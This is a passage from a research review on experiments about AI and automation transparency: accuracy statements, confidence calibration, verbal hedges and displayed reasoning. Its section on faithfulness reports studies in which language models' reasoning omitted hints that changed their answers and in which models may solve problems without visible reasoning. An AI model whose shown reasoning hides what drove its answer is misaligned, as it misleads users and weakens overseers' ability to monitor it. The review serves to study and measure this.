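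This kind of difference already complicated the early experiments. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, sorted the conditions of five studies into low, medium, high and, where there was a fourth, very high transparency. The low conditions gave basic information or a basic plan, and the medium conditions all added the agent's reasoning. The high conditions had much less in common:

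- Three studies added predicted outcomes, such as a bar graph of how much of a team's resources each route would use.
- Mercado and co-workers added uncertainty, telling participants, for example, that nobody knew how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.
- Wright and co-workers, whose participants guided a convoy, added the age of the report behind the agent's advice.

Three of the five studies measured trust by questionnaire, with mixed results. In Mercado's study, people trusted the agent's recommendations more in the high condition, which showed reasons and uncertainty, than in the low one. In a study by Selkowitz and co-workers, trust was higher when people saw predicted outcomes as well as reasons. Trust in a fourth display, which also showed uncertainty, did not differ significantly from trust in any of the others. The convoy study found no overall difference in trust between its three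 conditions, though trust tended to be lowest with reasons alone.

Bhaskara found that trust tended to increase with transparency up to a point, but could not tell which information was responsible. Mercado and Selkowitz may not contradict each other about uncertainty, since Mercado added it to a display of reasons and Selkowitz added it to a display of reasons and predicted outcomes. Higher trust is also not necessarily an improvement. Chen and colleagues did not expect trust to rise with transparency in general, because a display that reveals that an agent is unreliable should lower trust.

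The convoy study also shows how a label can make a result seem broader than it is. Participants who saw the agent's reason for a change of route, such as dense fog, accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. This advantage largely disappeared when the display also gave the age of the report. Bhaskara suggests that too much information may have made people complacent. They may instead have been unsure how to interpret an hour-old report, and Wright's team thought the extra line had created ambiguity. Calling this display "high transparency" makes the finding sound like a warning against telling people too much, although it added only the report's age.

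Other researchers use the same words more narrowly. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme from a 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft. By its account, low transparency is basic information about a system's intent or plan, medium is the reasoning behind its advice, and high is an estimate of its confidence in that advice. Neither the bar graph of resources nor the warning about the footpath would count as high transparency under this definition. Readers comparing "high" conditions across papers therefore have to check whether the word refers to predicted outcomes, confidence or simply the fullest display.

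Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), in *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, compared four models, including Lyons's and the SAT model, and examined five experiments. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary of the review, studies that used the SAT model differed in which information they placed at each level. Some studies that used the same model in similar settings also had inconsistent results on situation awareness, workload and performance. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson concluded that attempts to validate the models were largely incomplete or inconclusive.

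Differences in content could explain the inconsistent results, but five experiments are too few to establish this, and they also differed in their tasks and measures. Still, two experiments are not replications of each other just because they use the same model.

### What 17 experiments found

van de Merwe and colleagues looked beyond any single model. They searched for experiments from 2000 to the start of 2021 that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work, and 17 of the 1,575 papers they screened met their criteria. Eight used the SAT model, one used Lyons's, and eight drew on various other sources. Just over half (53%) concerned military tasks, mostly with drones and support for ground troops. The rest came from fields such as driving, aviation and nuclear power.

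Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness and found either an improvement or no effect. Some of the variation may come from how it was measured. One experiment on drone missions used two methods and found an improvement with only one, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which people are interrupted and asked what is going on. The other was a rating scale, which van de Merwe and colleagues suspect may reflect people's confidence in their own awareness.

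Only two studies found that putting more information on the screen increased mental workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the fuller displays. In the other, workload scores on a questionnaire rose, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. The remaining studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction.

The results for performance were clearest when people had to accept or reject an agent's proposals. Three studies of this kind found that participants accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones with greater transparency, and none found that decisions became less accurate. Some participants decided faster and others more slowly. People who supervised an agent and could intervene also tended to perform better with greater transparency. There was too little evidence to judge its effect on performance when people only monitored an agent.

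Three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators show why an overall trend doesn't reliably predict the effect of a particular display. In the first two, operators responded faster to problems and reported less workload when information about the automation appeared beside the relevant equipment on their usual screens, among other places. In the second, their situation awareness also improved when spoken messages included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

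In the third experiment, an agent started up the whole plant, and separate screens showed what it was doing. Operators detected fewer plant deviations with these screens than without them. The screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant, but the automation was also of a different type, so the experiments do not show that the separate screens caused this.

These findings are encouraging for transparency in general, with some reservations. Twelve of the 17 studies used participants who were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Statistical reporting was too uneven for van de Merwe and colleagues to combine the results numerically. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improved task performance on average, although other pooled analyses are more favourable. Van de Merwe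 and colleagues grouped the experiments by the participants' task rather than by the information displayed, and they left it to future work to determine which types of information are valuable.

The models are therefore most useful to experimenters as checklists. The designer of the guard's screen can draft a line for everything at each SAT level, label each line with which of the four kinds it belongs to, and delete any line the specification does not include. If the study is about risk, the groups' screens should differ only in the warning about the footpath, with the goal, the proposed action and any other lines kept identical. The published paper should reproduce both screens.

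## Testing transparency about reliability

Suppose a specification calls for telling radiologists how often the program is right. An experimenter could vary "accuracy" between two groups in three ways, but only one of them varies disclosure.

The program's actual accuracy is the share of its advice that is correct. Researchers vary it by changing the advice, for example by giving one group 36 correct flags out of 40 and another group 28, which tests the effect of a better or worse program. Experienced accuracy is what participants can work out from feedback, such as a confirmed diagnosis shown after each scan. This feedback also teaches them the task and shows them their own mistakes. Stated accuracy is what participants are told on the screen or in the instructions, and changing only this tests transparency.

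A program's actual accuracy, the accuracy a user observes and the accuracy the user is told may not match. The program might be right on 70% of a hospital's scans and on nine of the first ten that a radiologist checks, while the manufacturer claims 90% in its leaflet. If researchers give one group a more accurate program and also tell that group about the higher accuracy, they can't determine whether the accuracy or the information changed people's reliance.

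### Told one figure, shown another

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) separated a model's stated accuracy from the accuracy participants experienced. For each of 40 speed dates, online workers predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own.

In the first experiment, 1,994 people read that the model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or read nothing about it. Everyone received the same advice. To do this without lying, the researchers trained four models that had those accuracies on 500 other cases but made identical predictions for the 40 dates. After 20 dates, all participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80%.

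Before the feedback screen appeared, people followed the model more often if they had read a high accuracy figure. The difference was mainly between people who had read 90% or 95% and those who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. Before the feedback, the stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer. Afterwards, it accounted for about 1.4%. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer had no detectable effect.

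In the second experiment, 757 participants read that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. The stated accuracy still had an effect after participants had seen the model get everything right, but no detectable effect after they had seen it get only 55% right. The third experiment, with 1,042 participants and a wider gap between the stated figures (50% and 90%), found an effect in the 55% case too. The second experiment may therefore have missed an effect there only because its gap was too small for its sample size.

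The third experiment also has a design worth copying. Yin and colleagues showed different groups a model that was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates, then gave everyone the same advice on the last 20 and compared reliance there. People followed the model more if it had done better earlier, whichever figure they had read. The later advice was identical, so its quality can't explain the difference.

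Twenty cases is a small sample. A model that is right 80% of the time will quite often get only 14 of 20 right, or as many as 18. A figure based on 500 cases is much less subject to luck, though those cases may differ from the user's own. People who abandon the stated figure after a short trial could be making a mistake, and Yin and colleagues suggest that designers convey how uncertain estimates from such small samples are.

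In the first experiment, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate agreed with it more, rather than less, after learning that it had been only 80% accurate. This is probably because the same screen showed them their own scores, and only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. Experimenters who add feedback should therefore decide whether participants will learn about the system, themselves or both.

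### Assistants that are always wrong

Outside a laboratory, people rarely see a screen that scores the system's last 20 answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested people with and without such help. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with "an advisor". The advisor was GPT-4.5, a language model, instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the assigned answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the student's original answer and was right about half the time in every group.

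In that last conversation, 95% of students adopted the advisor's answer if the advisor had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students but didn't tell them the correct answers, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Without that feedback, the advisor's earlier accuracy made no detectable difference to later reliance.

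The students had been very unsure about these questions, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 participants to receive feedback or not. The last question was one they had answered correctly with high confidence, and the advisor now argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% gave in to an advisor that had always been right and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

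In the second experiment's first four conversations, the students were more likely to resist false arguments. When the advisor disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was the truthful advisor and 53% of the time if it was the false one. But resisting particular false arguments did not make them warier of the advisor later. Even students who rated the advisor as unreliable sometimes followed it. With feedback, those who had the always-wrong advisor rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, although 61% had just followed it, which a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown.

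The advisors were instructed to persuade, so they may have been more convincing than an assistant that makes honest mistakes. Participants also earned nothing for being right. The effects may therefore be larger or smaller in ordinary use, but the contrast between feedback and no feedback appeared in a randomised comparison as well as between the first two experiments.

No participant saw an accuracy figure, but all of them read a warning that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Without a group that didn't see the warning, the experiments can't show what effect it had, but it did not stop students from following an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row. The obvious next study would keep the condition without feedback and tell half of the participants how often the advisor had been right, to test whether disclosure can substitute for feedback.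 The speed-dating results suggest that a stated figure would have some effect, but the model there gave only a prediction and couldn't respond to participants' arguments.

### How to put the figure

*Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) proposes a model of how advice from an algorithm influences people compared with identical advice from humans. In the model, the influence depends on the level of transparency, which varies with whether and how the advisor's prediction performance is presented. Experimenters should treat whether to present performance and how to present it as separate choices. Adding an accuracy figure gives people new information, whereas rewriting "80%" as "8 out of 10" gives them the same information in another form. If the rewritten figure changes behaviour, it is probably easier to understand or more noticeable, and researchers should report that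 instead of calling it more transparent.

The format of an accuracy statement affected how much people relied on a machine in Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018). People followed the machine's predictions more when they saw a statement of its accuracy, even if the stated accuracy was only 50%, which is no better than sorting the reviews by coin toss. When the researchers added a frequency explanation, which expresses a percentage as a number of cases out of a given total, the 50% statement had almost the same effect as no statement. Perhaps some participants had taken the mere presence of a number as a sign of quality, and the frequencies helped them understand what it meant.

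Stating a machine's accuracy does not always make people rely on it more. In the speed-dating experiment, people who read "60%" behaved much like those who saw no figure. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which also concerned deceptive text, found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust in the machine's predictions. An experiment on stated accuracy should therefore include a group that sees no figure. To check whether participants understood the number, it should also ask them afterwards whether the machine was better than guessing and better than they were.

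### Confidence on the current case

A confidence rating for each case can show users which advice to doubt. Suppose a decision aid is right in 80 of 100 cases: 57 of the 60 it marks as high confidence and 23 of the 40 it marks as low confidence. A user working alone is right 70% of the time in both groups, and has no way other than the rating to tell good advice from bad.

If the user knows only the aid's overall accuracy, the best policy is to accept every answer, which gives 80 correct decisions. A user who can see the confidence marks does better by accepting the aid's answers on the 60 high-confidence cases and deciding the other 40 alone. The aid then contributes 57 correct decisions and the user 28, for a total of 85. The aid is no more accurate than before, and the five extra correct decisions come from the low-confidence cases, where the user gets 28 right and the aid would have got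 23.

Both policies are appropriate in Fok and Weld's strategy-graded sense, since the user chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. This standard treats every mistake as equally bad, which a study of risk would not do. A confidence mark is therefore useful only if it sometimes changes which answer the user should choose. If the cases that are hard for the aid are also hard for the user, who gets only 20 of those 40 right alone, accepting all the aid's answers is again the best policy, and the confidence marks add nothing. A user who takes "low confidence" to mean "ignore this" would then make 77 correct decisions, compared with 80 for someone who had never seen the marks.

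Experimenters can do this calculation before they recruit for the main experiment. They need the aid's accuracy at each confidence level and, from a small pilot, the accuracy of unaided users on the same cases. If perfect use of the display would add only one correct decision per 100, a null result will provide little evidence about whether people understand confidence.

### When the confidence is miscalibrated

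A confidence display is calibrated if advice marked 70% is right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. The table shows what happens in the same 100 cases if the aid's advice stays the same but the displayed percentages change. The user believes the percentages and knows that working alone gives 70% accuracy.

| Shown on the 60 stronger cases | Shown on the 40 weaker cases | What the user does | Correct decisions |
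|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57.5% | Accepts the 60, decides the 40 alone | 85 |
| 80% | 80% | Accepts everything | 80 |
| 99% | 75% | Accepts everything | 80 |
| 65% | 40% | Decides everything alone | 70 |

The display in the third row is overconfident, so the user follows wrong advice on the weaker cases. The display in the last row is underconfident, so the user rejects 57 pieces of good advice on the stronger cases. The display in the second row is calibrated, since advice marked 80% is right 80% of the time, but it is no more useful than the overall figure because it doesn't separate the stronger cases from the weaker ones. A display therefore has to be calibrated and give different figures for better and worse advice. Users can sometimes correct for a miscalibrated display that separates the cases well, if they know how far off it is.

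Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested miscalibration directly in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants decided whether each photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, which people got right 65.1% of the time without help. The AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups of 42 people, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Participants practised on ten photos, answered a survey and then judged 30 more, without learning whether any answer was correct.

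Accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points after people saw the calibrated AI's advice, but by only 7.2 points with the overconfident AI and 6.5 with the underconfident one. People switched to wrong advice more often when the AI was overconfident (a misuse rate of 41%, against 28% with the calibrated AI). They failed to switch to correct advice more often when it was underconfident (a disuse rate of 83%, against 73%). Li and colleagues seem to count all correct advice that didn't cause a switch as disuse, including advice that matched what the participant had already chosen, which would inflate these rates. They are not comparable with disuse rates from studies that count only rejected advice.

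Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one correctly identified the problem, and most of the rest thought the AI's confidence was about right. Participants' ratings of trust in the AI did not differ significantly between groups.

In Li and colleagues' study, "calibrated" means only that the AI's average confidence matched its overall accuracy. The confidence shown for each photo varied by up to 15 points around that average, so advice marked 80% was not necessarily right more often than advice marked 60%. A person who starts at about 65% accuracy and always follows an AI that is right 70% of the time gains only about five points. The calibrated group gained more, so participants must have told good advice from bad to some extent, but they could have used their own knowledge of the cities as well as the percentages.

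### Whether people can act on it

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues tested telling people about miscalibration as a remedy. Before the ten practice photos, participants read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also learned the right answer after each practice photo and the AI's overall accuracy at the end.

About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now identified the problem. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell from 41% to 32%. But people more often failed to switch to correct advice (80% instead of 73%), and their accuracy improved by 8.0 points, not significantly different from the 7.2-point improvement without help. Trust in the AI's predictions also fell, from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

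People can know that a percentage is too high without knowing what to do about a particular photo. The warning may have made that decision harder. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap in the experiment was 10. Someone who took 20 points off an 80% claim would get 60%, which is lower than the average person's accuracy alone, and would reasonably reject the advice. Replacing each figure with a corrected one would have spared people this arithmetic. People also received both the warning and feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them reduced misuse and which made people too wary. Separating their effects would require one group that gets only the warning and another that gets only the feedback.

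Another experiment suggests that people may believe a confidence figure without acting on it. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the speed-dating task with 1,224 participants. They varied the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%), its observed accuracy over the first 20 dates (55% or 95%) and its confidence (50% to 80% for half of the participants, 80% to 100% for the others).

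Higher displayed confidence made people think the model's predictions were more likely to be right. In the groups whose model was right on 55% of the first 20 dates, the difference was about seven percentage points. But higher confidence had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model or how much they said they trusted it. Observed accuracy had much larger effects on both, and stated accuracy also affected how often people followed the model. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also suspect that the displayed confidence anchored participants' own estimates, since participants gave them on the same scale from 0 to 1.

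The experiment compared people whose model was always fairly confident with people whose model was always less so. It did not test whether each person relied more on the model's surer predictions, so the result doesn't show that confidence displays are useless. In the earlier example, the benefit came entirely from treating 60 cases differently from 40 others. Rechkemmer and Yin cite an experiment in which people trusted a model more on the cases where its confidence was higher. A study of whether people can use confidence to sort advice should vary it from case to case for the same user, keep it calibrated, and count how much right and wrong advice the user accepts at each confidence level.

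### Numbers and hedges

Chatbots often express confidence in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the percentages in the paper's list are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses to each phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may reflect the responses of only four people. The difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be explained by so few responses.

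People relied on answers that began "I would answer it's", one of the phrases in the list, 68% of the time. This was as often as for "I'm fairly sure it's", although the first phrase does not indicate certainty. People may therefore take an answer without a hedge as fairly confident, so it is not a neutral control condition. If a study finds that hedges reduce reliance, part of the reason may be that the unhedged answers encouraged too much of it.

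Words also make calibration harder to check. A researcher can compare "70%" with the share of such answers that were right, but "fairly sure" has no agreed value. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a procedure that helps. A language model receives a question and its correct answer, and writes ten sentences giving the answer at each of five confidence levels. People then annotate the sentences. An experimenter could use such ratings to choose phrases that most people interpret in the same way, and then check how often the system is right when it uses each phrase. The lowest level is better left out because the model is told to decline to reply at that level, which withholds the advice instead of hedging it.

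*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) examines a separate question, whether language models choose hedges that match their own confidence. It cites a 2024 study by Kim, Liao and colleagues of how phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." affect users' reliance and trust. An experiment on users can fix the answers and hedges in advance so that it doesn't depend on the model's choice of words. In the worked example, one group would see "I'm not sure, maybe it's" before the 40 low-confidence answers and "I am certain it's" before the other 60, while a second group would see "57.5%" and "95%" instead. The phrases might lead people to reject nearly all of the 40. That would suit a user who is correct 70% of the time alone, but a user who is correct only half the time would do better to accept them. With the percentages, both users could compare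 the aid's accuracy with their own.

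## Testing transparency about reasoning

A radiologist can use a confidence figure to decide which flags to doubt, but not to work out what might be wrong with them. A reason such as "irregular edge" could help with that, because she can compare it with the scan. But researchers testing whether reasons help have shown participants very different things under that name, and some of these displays contain little information about how the system reached its answer.

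### Five displays of reasoning

Most displays of reasoning are one of the following:

- Input features, meaning the parts of a case that most affected the output. The outline round the pale spot is an example, and so is LIME's short list of symptoms.
- A general account of the method, which is the same for every case, such as "The program compares the edge and size of each spot with last year's scan."
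- A justification written after the fact. A person or a language model starts from the finished answer and writes an argument for it.
- A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a language model generates on the way to its answer. Developers have models generate it mainly because it improves the answers.
- A summary of a trace, which a second model often writes.

A reader can't easily tell a trace, a summary and a justification apart, because all three are fluent text leading to an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries rather than traces. A published experiment should therefore report who or what wrote the text, from what material and with what instructions.

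Before chatbots were common, researchers mostly tested the effects of showing people a system's input features or explaining its method. In Kizilcec's 2016 experiment, an algorithm adjusted the marks that students in an online course had received from their classmates. Students whose final grades were lower than they expected trusted the process more if they had read how the adjustment worked, but also seeing the raw marks undid the benefit. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-workers (2021) had people estimate apartment prices using a model whose formula was either visible or hidden. People who saw a simple formula could better anticipate the model's predictions but did not follow them more closely. Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes.

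Participants in the apartment experiment saw the formula that produced the predictions, but it is an open question whether the reasoning a language model displays has much to do with how it reached its answer.

### Whether the text reflects the process

A display of reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. An unfaithful reason can still be true. Suppose the hospital's program has learned to flag scans from the portable machine, which staff use for the sickest patients, but the screen gives "irregular edge" as the reason. The edge may be irregular, but the program flagged the scan because of the machine, and the radiologist has no way to discover this.

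Researchers look for inconsistencies in a language model's behaviour because they can't read its internal process directly. In one method, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

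*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) used six types of hint to test whether models' reasoning mentions the hints that affect their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so participants shouldn't take length as a sign of openness.

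Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Reasoning that leaves out an influential hint is unfaithful, but reasoning that mentions the hint could still misdescribe everything else.

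A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answer texts that followed. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress acknowledgements in what they show users. The gap could also arise because answer texts are usually shorter and are meant to answer the question, not to list what influenced the answer. In either case, participants who see only the answer text may miss information that was in the trace.

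*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard tests without any planted hints. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when the question is reversed, giving a plausible argument each time. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that some models can also solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning.

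An experiment with an unfaithful trace tests the appearance of transparency. It can show how people respond to text that looks like reasoning, but not what they would do if they knew how the system reached its answer. Their response is still worth knowing because chatbot users read such text every day. Participants are unlikely to notice that a trace is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who saw one explanation at a time found answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones.

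Experimenters who need faithful reasons can build a system whose answers depend on the reasons it gives. Young describes a method in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program, and the program calculates the answer. Participants who read the program can see what produced the answer, though not why the model translated the question that way. The method suits arithmetic and logic puzzles better than chest scans. A simple set of written rules would also work if researchers can find a task suited to it.

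### When people know something the AI doesn't

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether reading an AI's reasoning affects how people use their own information. Their 752 online participants played hiring managers. Each candidate was rated from 1 to 5 on education, experience and personality fit, and the correct decisions came from a formula that gave personality fit the most weight.

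Participants first studied ten past decisions. They then judged 20 candidates knowing only education and experience, and another 20 knowing personality fit as well. The AI never had the personality rating, and the researchers told participants so before the second half. The researchers had chosen the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than unaided people in the first half and less accurate in the second. For each candidate, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. They received no feedback between candidates.

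One group saw the words "AI is thinking" and then the recommendation. A second group read a paragraph of reasoning, and a third read a longer version with three lines of argument. The first group waited as long as the second, so waiting time can't explain the difference between them.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, first half | Agreement with the AI, second half | Accuracy gain from first half to second |
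|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

All three groups used the personality rating, since they became more accurate and agreed with the AI less once they had it. But the two groups that read reasoning still agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often than the group that didn't, and their accuracy improved less. The length of the reasoning had no detectable effect on agreement. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that reasoning led people to trust the AI too much and neglect information that only they had. They use agreement to measure trust, although it measures reliance.

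The accuracy gains are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear. Each gain is the change in a group's accuracy from the first half to the second, and Chen, Gao and Liang report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI was more accurate than participants. The group shown reasoning therefore had less room to improve, and its smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean it finished lower. The higher agreement with the AI in the second half is stronger evidence, because participants then had better information than the AI, but the most direct test would be to compare how often each group accepted wrong recommendations in that half.

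The participants read reasoning that a language model had shortened, because the original reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the recommendations, was too long for the experiment. For the extensive version, the researchers asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, written in the first person as if the writer were still working it out. For the brief version, they ruled out indecisive conclusions such as "difficult to decide".

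Chen, Gao and Liang had expected that reasoning might help people because it naturally contains self-checks and signs of uncertainty. Instructions like these would tend to remove both. The experiment is therefore good evidence about tidy summaries that argue for a decision, which resemble justifications written after the fact. Raw traces that keep these features might have a different effect.

### When half of the answers are wrong

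Palod and colleagues compared full traces with summaries and justifications in one experiment. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong. The researchers wanted problems that participants could follow but not solve, so that the text on the screen would matter to their judgements. They paid participants a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgement.

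The experiment had five conditions with 25 people in each. One group saw only the problem and the answer. The others also saw the full trace from DeepSeek-R1, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
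|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust here is the share of accepted answers that were actually wrong. Someone who accepted all eight answers would score 50%.

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and increased false trust compared with the bare answer. False trust was highest with the answer alone, which they attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. People who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. If that pattern is real, the traces helped people tell right answers from wrong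 ones.

Acceptance of wrong answers rose only with the one-sided argument, by about four percentage points. Each acceptance rate comes from roughly 100 judgements, so chance could easily explain both this increase and the 11-point difference between the one-sided and two-sided arguments. The trial was too small to rank the displays, but the two-sided argument had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers and deserves a larger trial.

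The ratings of helpfulness differed much more. Participants said the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases with the one-sided argument, but only 56.5% with the full trace. The one-sided argument came from a model that hadn't produced the answer. People can therefore rate a system as most transparent when the text has the least to do with its reasoning, so a questionnaire about perceived transparency can't replace checking whether the text reflects that reasoning.

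### Mistakes inside the reasoning

An AI's reasoning can protect people from bad advice only if they notice when the reasoning is faulty. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do by planting faults in the reasoning. The study used 400 moral scenarios, each made up of a picture and a short text, with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers checked the reasoning for errors, then either left it sound or introduced a fault by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

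Each of 800 participants saw one scenario. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

The missing step was the hardest fault for participants to find. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but they have to infer that a step is missing. Some participants may also have thought the step too obvious to state. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common fault in unaltered reasoning from six models, so people may most often encounter the kind of fault they are worst at noticing.

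People's trust in the system correlated closely with their agreement with the verdict (0.82). Park and colleagues infer that users often equate the two regardless of flaws in the reasoning, but "regardless" seems too strong, since trust was about a point lower when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail. The difference depended on whether people noticed the flaws. Among those who read faulty reasoning, trust averaged 1.99 if they reported an error and 3.12 if they didn't, which is nearly as high as for sound reasoning. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of cause is unclear. People may overlook errors because they like the verdict, or accept the verdict because they have seen no errors.

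The researchers also varied how confident the text sounded. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the text was full of words like "perhaps", 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it used phrases like "without doubt". Confident wording didn't detectably change trust or agreement. The percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound and reporting an error was a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have made people less inclined to report errors in general, worse at spotting real ones, or both.

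All participants had to answer a direct question about errors before they rated anything else. Readers who don't expect such a question would probably catch fewer errors.

### Persuasion or verification

An AI's reasons might persuade people, if the mere presence of an argument makes an answer seem well supported. They might also help people verify the answer by giving them something to check. Persuasion should increase acceptance of both right and wrong advice, while verification should increase acceptance of right advice and reduce acceptance of wrong advice. An experiment can distinguish the two only if some of the advice is wrong and the researchers report acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately.

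According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and co-workers found in 2021, before chatbots were widespread, that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. This pattern is typical of persuasion. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with chatbot text, but also found a display that had a different effect.

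Kim and colleagues had 308 participants each answer eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on four of them. Theta's answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it wasn't, so these were justifications written after the fact. They state that such text describes why an answer is correct, and not necessarily why a model gave it.

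| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with the bare wrong answers more than with the bare right ones because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as we would expect if they persuaded people. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as we would expect if people used them to check the answers. Across right and wrong answers, participants were correct on average 44.5% of the time with the bare answer, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources but no explanation.

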